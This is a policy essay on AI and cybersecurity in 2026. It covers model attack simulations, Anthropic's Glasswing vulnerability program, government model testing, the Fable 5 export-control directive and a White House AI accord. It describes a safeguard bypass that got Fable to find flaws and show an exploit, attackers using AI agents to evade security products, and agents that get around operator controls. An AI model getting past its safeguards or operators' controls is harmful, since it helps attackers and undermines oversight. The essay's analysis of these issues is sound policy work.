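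Many attacks don't depend on a new flaw. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the congressional audit office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents against devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. The victims needed someone to turn on the second check, and access to source code would not have helped them.

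A long attack gives defenders more chances to notice it, and AI can help them watch. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) says that banks already use software that flags a suspicious payment within milliseconds. It calls for similar systems that learn how a power grid normally behaves, so that they can spot an intruder before equipment fails. Anthropic has said that one partner bank used Anthropic's Mythos model to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*.

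The history of fuzzers is therefore good evidence that companies with plenty of engineers can adjust to much better bug-finding, but weaker evidence about organizations that don't write software, can't fix the software they use, and have nobody watching their networks at night.

### What models can do as attackers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network to measure how far a model can get in an attack on its own. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version later completed it in 6 of 10. According to The Indian Express, Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's attack simulations.

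With only ten runs each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. Even the lower rate is a concern, because an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds 30 percent of the time, five independent tries give it an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). At a 60 percent success rate, that chance is 99 percent.

That calculation assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts, which is close to how the simulation worked. It had no human defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off an alarm. The results are therefore more informative about a small organization with no security staff than about a large bank, which might detect the first failed attempt and block the next.

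The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete unaided, measured by how long an expert would take. In late 2025 it estimated that this length doubled about every eight months. Its May 2026 publication *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a related measure, based on the software tasks that the research organization METR uses. The two figures cover different tasks, so they don't prove that progress in hacking has sped up by that much. The difference matters for planning defenses because a model that can handle a one-hour task today would handle a task of almost three hours after a year at the slower rate, and one of about seven hours at the faster rate.

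All such numbers need some caution, because GAO found that experts have no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defense. Real attackers are already using agents, however. Attackers can buy defensive software too, and GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which one had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products to find out what would escape detection.

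### Programs that find and fix flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in copies of widely used open-source software without human help. The organizers had planted most of the flaws.

Google's Big Sleep agent looks for flaws in real software, and its CodeMender agent writes patches. Human researchers check the patches before Google sends them to maintainers. In October 2025, Google said that CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months.

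Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is the largest test so far with published numbers. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview before any public release. These organizations included Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services and JPMorganChase, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts twelve major technology partners at the start and about 150 more organizations, in over 15 countries, after the program expanded. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

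| Program | Flaws found | Flaws fixed | Time to patch | Whose software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, by DARPA's count | 54 of 70 planted flaws, plus 18 real ones | 43 planted and 11 real | 45 minutes on average | Open-source projects |
| CodeMender, by Google's count | — | 72 | — | Open-source projects |
| Glasswing at Mozilla, by Anthropic's and Mozilla's accounts | 271 | 271 | — | The Firefox browser |
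| Glasswing at Cloudflare, by Anthropic's account | 2,000, of which 400 were high or critical severity | — | — | Cloudflare's own systems |
| Glasswing's open-source scan, by Anthropic's count to November 2, 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 217 | About two weeks for serious flaws, as of May | Open-source projects |

The 45-minute figure from DARPA's contest shows how quickly software can find and patch a flaw. It doesn't measure how long a real flaw would stay dangerous, because it excludes the time maintainers take to accept a patch and users take to install it.

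Mozilla's result is the most encouraging. Its own engineers write Firefox, so they could act on each report immediately and send the new version to users. The 271 flaws were more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. The increase is also worrying, because most of those flaws were presumably already in the browser when the weaker model searched it, and a stronger model may find more.

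The open-source scan went much less smoothly. On October 8 Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By November 2 the total had grown to almost 38,000. Anthropic's public progress ledger listed 7,349 findings. Of these, 5,276 remained after removal of duplicates and findings Anthropic had withdrawn, and maintainers had fixed 217 of the remainder, or about 4 percent.

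Newly reported flaws explain only part of this. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a dashboard showing that Anthropic had already told maintainers about 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by May 22. Even if all 217 fixes were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 14 percent of them after more than five months, well past the usual 90 days.

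The two-week average that Anthropic published for patching a serious flaw understates how long patching takes, because such an average leaves out flaws that nobody has patched yet. At the time, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

### Checking the companies' numbers

Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them, but outside security firms did check a sample for Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, they assessed 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 percent to be real, but only 62.4 percent to be high or critical. This suggests that the model is better at finding flaws than at rating their severity.

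Patrick Garrity has kept the most detailed independent count, for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. He calls the numbers damning in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). His earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), counted 202 fixes in early September. Over the next eight weeks or so, the ledger gained thousands of new findings but only 15 more fixes.

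At 15 fixes every eight weeks, maintainers would need about fifty years to clear the flaws still open. That rate is hard to believe, and it is more likely that the ledger misses many fixes, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. Garrity's own list also suggests that the ledger is incomplete. He has found 442 entries attributable to Anthropic in the public catalog of known flaws, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and publishers often wait for a fix before they add an entry. The ledger also leaves out what partners such as Mozilla repair in their own products. The true share of flaws fixed is therefore probably higher than 4 percent, but it would have to be many times higher to keep up with the findings.

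Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 flaws, and he takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders found and fixed flaws before attackers could use them. His evidence on duplicates is more worrying. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, which he attributes to other people finding the same flaws while the reports sat in a queue. If other researchers can find them, some attackers probably can too.

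To speed up the process, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic has also sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Both steps remove Anthropic's bottleneck by moving the work to maintainers, who mostly have less time and money. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for moving data over the internet, had received 45 reports through Glasswing by early November. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could examine, he had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. About a quarter of the reports he had decided on were real flaws, whereas Anthropic claims 94.2 percent for its findings overall. The gap may partly reflect whether the reports had been reviewed, and one project is a tiny sample. But a maintainer who has to reject three reports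 for each one worth fixing may soon stop reading them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier was pleased that the model was finding flaws but thought something about the data was odd. He objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but it could publish more about its methods and about the flaws that maintainers have already fixed. Outsiders could then check how many of those flaws were dangerous.

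Even Garrity says that models are good at finding flaws. But the evidence suggests that finding them was never the hardest part of defense for most open-source projects, and that further improvement will mainly lengthen the queue. Paying maintainers, or building agents whose patches they can trust, would help more. Google's 72 fixes are few compared with 38,000 findings, but a human has already checked each fix.

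### Early access as a control on the model

Glasswing gives defenders a head start only because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else. According to Engadget, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos. If Anthropic had released it publicly in April, attackers could have searched the same 1,000 projects on the same day as defenders, and the long wait for patches would have been far more dangerous.

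OpenAI has made a similar choice. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, refuses advanced cyber requests. In September 2026 OpenAI planned to widen access and relax those restrictions through a program called Daybreak.

These are the best-funded cyber-defense efforts in the debate, and both depend on limiting release. This is a problem for anyone who wants to defend targets without restricting models. Defenders can use a model that everybody has, as they do with fuzzers, but then they have no time to prepare before attackers can use it too. An advocate of targeted defense could reply that the companies limited access voluntarily, so no law was necessary. That reply holds as long as every leading developer does the same. The head start ends once one competitor releases an equally good model without restrictions, or an open-weight model catches up.

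Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient. Since they don't reject every short-term limit on access, they would probably call Glasswing a modest and temporary exception. But Glasswing's defensive value depends heavily on that limit, because patches that take months to reach users are only useful if attackers are months behind.

Limited access also has drawbacks. A private company decides who gets protected first, and the first partners were among the richest companies in the world. A small software firm outside the program has to defend its product with a weaker model than its larger rivals have. Security researchers outside big institutions, who find many flaws, are also at a disadvantage. A government could set criteria for access, such as priority for the makers of hospital and water-system software. But it would then be deciding who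 may use a model, which is a step toward the general rules that most optimists oppose.

### Hospitals, schools and small utilities

A rural hospital benefits from Glasswing without joining it, because it runs software from the companies that did. But it also has more patches to install. According to Engadget, Microsoft has warned customers that its regular sets of patches will keep getting larger for some time, apparently because of what Mythos found. A large bank has a team to handle them, but a hospital with two technicians has to decide which patches can wait, and will sometimes choose wrong.

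Attackers have already been testing such places. In July 2026 they hit water and wastewater systems in several states, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). In October, government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) describes the outages and quotes a November 18 letter in which Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, told the White House that "our defences are not keeping pace."

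Narayanan and Kapoor propose AI-assisted red-teaming for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, in which friendly experts would use AI to attack these organizations and find their weak points. They would also extend bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws, beyond technology companies. Both ideas would uncover problems, but, like the open-source maintainers, a school district that can't afford to replace its old servers would learn about more flaws that it can't afford to fix. Any such program needs a repair budget, and it would be sensible to spend more on repairs than on tests.

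Nouri's proposal is closer to what these organizations lack. He wants small utilities, schools and local governments to get tools that someone else has already tested, instructions for installing them, and public support to run them. The testing matters because a small buyer can't easily tell a good product from a bad one. GAO's list of obstacles includes cost, a shortage of people with AI skills and the difficulty of fitting new tools into old systems. GAO also warns that generative AI can itself give attackers new ways in, and suggests keeping a simpler backup, such as manual procedures, for critical security functions in case an AI tool fails.

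Organizations have weak incentives to pay for these defenses. A hospital that spends an extra million dollars on security has less to spend on nurses, and part of the benefit goes to other hospitals that an intruder might have reached through its network. Fines for weak security would give hospitals more reason to invest, but many don't have the money. Software companies could reduce their customers' need for technicians by making products that update themselves and are secure when first installed. Public money is the obvious way to cover the remaining costs, and a levy on AI developers is one way to raise it.

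The US government has mostly started small so far. The national cyber director has begun a pilot project for rural hospitals in South Carolina, according to CyberScoop, which also published Starks (2026), *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. After President Trump's June executive order, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a stricter directive that gave federal agencies as little as three days to patch the most dangerous flaws. The directive doesn't apply to hospitals or water utilities, and many of them couldn't meet such a deadline anyway.

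Better equipment would help even if AI attacks proved rarer than people fear. A wave of outages in November 2026 interrupted US air travel and some banking services. The country's top homeland security official said aging computers had caused the outages, not cyberattacks.

### The White House task force and liability

Organizations often keep quiet about an attack because reporting it may lead to investigations and lawsuits, so other potential victims learn about the method too late. President Trump's AI task force, which he set up in the autumn and calls the Super Intelligence Force, has tried to change this. At its first meeting, in October, it agreed to create ways for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches and hacks but discussed no new laws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

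On November 12, the task force went further and encouraged regulators not to punish companies when an attacker's AI overwhelms their defenses, according to Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*. It argued that protections that were reasonable a short time ago may no longer be enough. The relief would last 12 months and could be extended, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic summary of a Bloomberg report.

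News accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller describes relief for companies that suffer an attack. Reuters, in a story CNA carried, mentions providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks, energy companies and emergency services. Bloomberg reports that the aim is to get AI companies to report serious incidents. That is softer than the task force's position in October, when it warned developers to report and fix such incidents or face unspecified consequences.

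A hospital that fears a fine may hide an attack, so promising not to fine hospitals that report attacks could help others defend themselves. But an AI company whose agent breaks into someone else's network could have controlled the agent better, and protecting that company from fines would weaken its reason to do so.

Even for victims, a broad promise could backfire. Fear of regulators is one of the few things that make some companies spend on security, and after an attack almost any company could say that AI overwhelmed it. The February attack in GAO's report involved commercial AI services, but a second login check might have stopped it. Regulators could instead protect only companies that report quickly and had taken basic precautions. That would encourage reporting without rewarding neglect, and it would be more generous to victims than Buterin's plan to hold the owners of hijacked equipment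 liable.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

Companies also warn one another about attacks, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes this legally safer. It protects companies from lawsuits over the threat information they share, exempts the sharing from antitrust rules and keeps what they tell the government confidential. It also permits some monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the law with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that got into American telephone networks. Investigators shared what they learned with 80 other countries.

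Congress set the law to expire after ten years and has struggled to renew it. The protections lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and again for a few days around the start of February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest short extension expires on December 11, and as of November 23, Congress had not renewed the law beyond that date.

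The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the law through 2035. The bill would also add definitions for AI and update the sharing procedures, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Senate's defense bill has no such extension, and the Senate voted in July not to begin debating it, for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it also stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to remove speech. Starks notes that the administration's cyber officials want Congress to renew the law without conditions.

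It is hard to show that the lapses did much harm. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, said he hadn't noticed much change, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also described the effect of the 2025 lapse as limited. But both lapses were short, many companies could expect Congress to renew the law, and the February extension applied retroactively. Company lawyers might be more cautious if the law expired and no renewal was expected.

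More depends on the 2015 law now than when it was passed. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share the flaws that AI systems find, to avoid duplicating work, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The Treasury Department's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is meant to help industry and government find and patch flaws quickly. Industry associations told House leaders that Gold Eagle would be at risk without the 2015 law, Federal News Network reports. Renewing the law unchanged would leave companies unsure whether it covers reports about AI tools, because it was written before generative AI. The experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as one of the main problems for defenders.

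Narayanan and Kapoor said that resilience would work only if the government got better at ordinary policymaking. Extending this law should be an easy test of that. It restricts nobody, it has supporters in both parties, and 35 business groups asked Congress to extend it. But for more than a year, Congress has passed only temporary extensions.

A compulsory reporting system is also late. Congress passed a law in 2022 that would require many companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The cybersecurity agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which will probably take effect in early 2027, according to The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The rule would generally exempt small businesses, which spares them paperwork but may mean that officials receive the fewest reports from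 some of the companies least able to defend themselves.

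## Government testing of models for national security

Anthropic itself decided that Mythos Preview would be too useful to attackers and kept it from the public. Governments want to make such judgments without relying on the developer, so they test models too. Optimists about AI generally accept government testing alongside DNA screening and cyber defense, although it is much less targeted than those two.

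Testers look for particular dangers, but a bad result that delays a model's release affects everyone waiting to use it, including programmers and students with no interest in hacking, whereas a flagged order for synthetic DNA delays only one customer. How many people testing affects therefore depends mostly on what officials do with the results.

### How testers examine a model

A tester first needs access to the model. Testing it with the developer's filters on, as a customer would use it, shows how well the filters work, while testing it with the filters off shows what an attacker could do after getting around them or stealing the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer and is for trusted organizations that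 defend networks.

The tester then gives the model a set of tasks, which is sometimes a written exam. One such exam is DualChem, which the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question had a dangerous use, and they did not become more likely to refuse as the risk rose and the benefit fell.

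A score of 67 percent means little unless we know how people would do on the same test. Comparing a model with experts shows whether it could stand in for a specialist whom an attacker can't recruit. The UK AI Security Institute makes this comparison when it estimates how long a human expert would need for its simulated attack. Comparing beginners who have a model with beginners who don't, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial, measures uplift more directly. But such a trial takes months, and the developer may have released a better model by then.

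Testing AI agents is harder than marking an exam. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether it booked the right flight would miss any serious mistake it made along the way. There is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world.

Testers also have to keep their questions secret, because a model that has seen a test in training may do well on it without having the skill. Scale withholds DualChem's data for this reason. But outsiders can't easily check whether a secret test is any good.

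If a model completes a simulated attack, testers know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and time they gave it. A hacker with better software around the same model might succeed a month later.

Tests of safeguards have a similar limit. If testers try 300 independent ways of getting past a filter and none works, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But if the true success rate is 1 in 200, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 78 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78). Monitoring therefore matters as well as filters, because a developer who is watching the account may stop the attacker first.

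Even with a perfect test, officials would still have to decide how much hacking skill is too much, and whether defenders would lose more than attackers if the model stayed private.

### From "safety" to "security"

Governments first described testing AI models as safety work. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from leading developers to test their models before release, and the United States and Britain each set up an AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before release.

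Britain and the United States both renamed their institutes in 2025. In February, Britain's became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed its institute CAISI, gave it a similar list of dangers and promised that it would help industry instead of regulating it. In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump had told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

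The new names made it easier for people who associated "safety" with censorship or red tape to support testing. Companies kept signing up. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and others agreed to give the federal government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favors secrecy and executive discretion and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

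But the focus on specific security threats has not entirely excluded misalignment. In October 2026 the American center, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. The practices include shutting down the behavior, confirming containment before an agent resumes work, and telling the government.

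### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's June order gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber skills of AI models, according to the text published by the White House. The NSA director then decides which models need special attention as "covered frontier models". Only hacking ability counts toward the threshold, so a model that was very good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered.

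A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development will qualify. It can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get the model after the government's preview of up to 30 days. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model before its public release, so customers could wait much longer than 30 days.

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that the original draft asked for access up to 90 days before release. If Ball is right about how developers earn back their training costs, a 90-day wait could have taken up much of the profitable period. Pompilio (2026) reports in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. More than one draft was therefore probably in circulation.

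The order does not penalize companies that stay out. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that such companies may find it harder to win government contracts, get early help from federal cybersecurity programs or become trusted partners. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the order voluntary in form but says it builds "significant institutional architecture".

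The order's clause against mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits only stops officials from citing the section on frontier models as the basis for such requirements. Another part of the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The order also favored traditional national security agencies in a dispute over who should lead. Officials had reportedly pushed for those agencies to control the issue, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. NIST, the civilian agency that houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the process, and the order does not require the NSA director to consult it about particular models.

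The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging cyber skills because it knows how serious attackers work and can keep a test secret. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw stay unfixed, and it is a less obvious judge of chemistry and biology. A civilian center such as CAISI can publish its findings, which helps hospitals and smaller companies that will never see a classified report. The government could have the NSA run the secret cyber tests and CAISI publish what it safely can. Instead, within days of the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

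### What the government has done since

An official told reporters that the agencies had finished the testing framework by their August 1 deadline (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on August 4 (Semafor, *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). People expected the framework to resemble the tests already under way. It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

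Secrecy is sensible for the test questions but much harder to justify for the whole procedure. If the procedure is secret, a company that missed the briefing can't judge whether to take part, and the public can't tell whether officials are following their own rules.

CAISI has struggled. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. The center still had no permanent leader in early November. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Levi and colleagues think the British institute also has a more established role, although its testing is voluntary too.

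By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Others hope that closeness to the president will bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to detect any softening without published results.

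President Trump's AI task force may propose something more permanent. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it has 120 days from mid-October to advise on how the government should handle AI. The report it commissioned will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic concerns the models themselves, regardless of how they are used.

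### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the order and more than seven weeks before the classified process was due. By then, American and British government testers, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior.

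Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. It got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

On June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' sources. The Commerce Department's export-control directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to block every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic says the directive did not explain the security concern in any detail and officials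 described the evidence only verbally.

The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. According to SOFX, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it gave access to Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. Anthropic says the bypass exposed nothing unique to Mythos. When Anthropic tried other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

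If Anthropic is right, the directive kept almost nothing from attackers. The company had an obvious interest in concluding this, but its claim is specific and Amazon could have disputed it. The government's case is harder to assess because, as Just Security noted, officials had not published the order, its legal basis or their reasons for it.

The standoff ended in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos for a select group of American companies and federal agencies, more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable's users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

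Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, thought highly of safeguards that another part of the department had treated as an emergency.

Anthropic made four commitments when it announced the return:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic staff will work alongside the testers.
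- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work toward a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it requires and how easily others could learn it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. Officials could use such a scale to decide when to step in, but the same behavior would score lower on the first criterion as other models improve, so the standard could loosen while the danger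 grows.

These promises are voluntary, but Anthropic made them under pressure. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic also relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to investors who might worry that the government could switch off its main product again. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned no matching promise from the government to publish criteria or explain future decisions.

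### Improvised bans or sufficient powers

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, regards the directive as the mandatory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed, "applied with even less process than the voluntary framework it replaced". Anthropic argues that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything. On this reading, testing without legal standards leads to improvised bans, because officials who learn something alarming have no agreed way to judge it and use whatever power they have.

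OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request supports this reading. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI also shared its first partners' details with the authorities. OpenAI complied without a directive, presumably because it had just seen the government issue one.

The opposite reading is that existing security powers are enough. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out this argument, which the firm finds persuasive. Export controls have long covered software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. If officials think foreigners might be about to get a dangerous capability, it is prudent to stop access first and argue about the details later. The government did that, Anthropic improved its filter, and the controls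 ended within three weeks, without a new regulator or licensing law.

This argument is strongest on speed, because a month-long procedure would have been useless if the bypass had been as bad as Sacks said. But the argument depends on a legal theory that lawyers dispute. The most likely authority is a 2018 export-control law that lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a license for certain activities, which Commerce has often done for chip exports to China. The directive was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

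Foreign customers who use Fable send it text and get text back, but never receive the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear, and he has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology. An essay in the Harvard Law Review replies that the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. It adds that the government has previously said that potential access alone does not count as releasing technology.

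Export control is also poorly suited to preventing misuse. A criminal in Ohio can misuse a model as easily as one abroad, and the directive stopped the one in Ohio only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to review which foreign nationals can use their AI tools. If developers build reliable nationality checks, the next such directive would lock out foreign engineers who defend networks but not American criminals.

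The case therefore shows that the government has enough power to stop a model, but it does not show that the government has a good way to decide when to. More testing alone would not have fixed this, since both governments had already tested Fable. Congress could let officials suspend a model briefly in an emergency if they state their reasons and a court or independent body reviews those reasons within days. That would keep the speed that defenders of existing powers value. It would also suit Anthropic. Two days before the directive, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported, and Anthropic objected that the government had used such a power without a clear and fair statutory process.

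### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on what he calls super intelligence. ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI.

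The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor will assess it independently. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

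The accord is much broader than the June order. It covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the companies also promised that their models would not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Its controls apply to frontier models during training, before any customers could misuse them. It resembles a general frontier model rule in everything except legal force, and the signatories say it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

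An outside auditor could be an improvement if it gets broad access and can publish its conclusions. But the companies can limit what auditors see and end the arrangement, and by early November the administration had not said how it would check that the promises were being kept. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asks what government testers are supposed to do if companies also hire their own evaluators. One sensible division would be for auditors to check a company's internal controls and for government testers to handle questions that need classified knowledge, such as whether a model can break into a military network.

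### Information without a veto

The main American arrangements differ most in what they cover and what happens after a bad result.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Binding on the developer? | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | No | Testers tell the developer and officials |
| June 2 order | Cyber skills above a classified threshold | No | Officials get early access and help choose the first users |
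| Fable directive | One reported way around one model's safeguards | Yes | Foreign nationals lose access |
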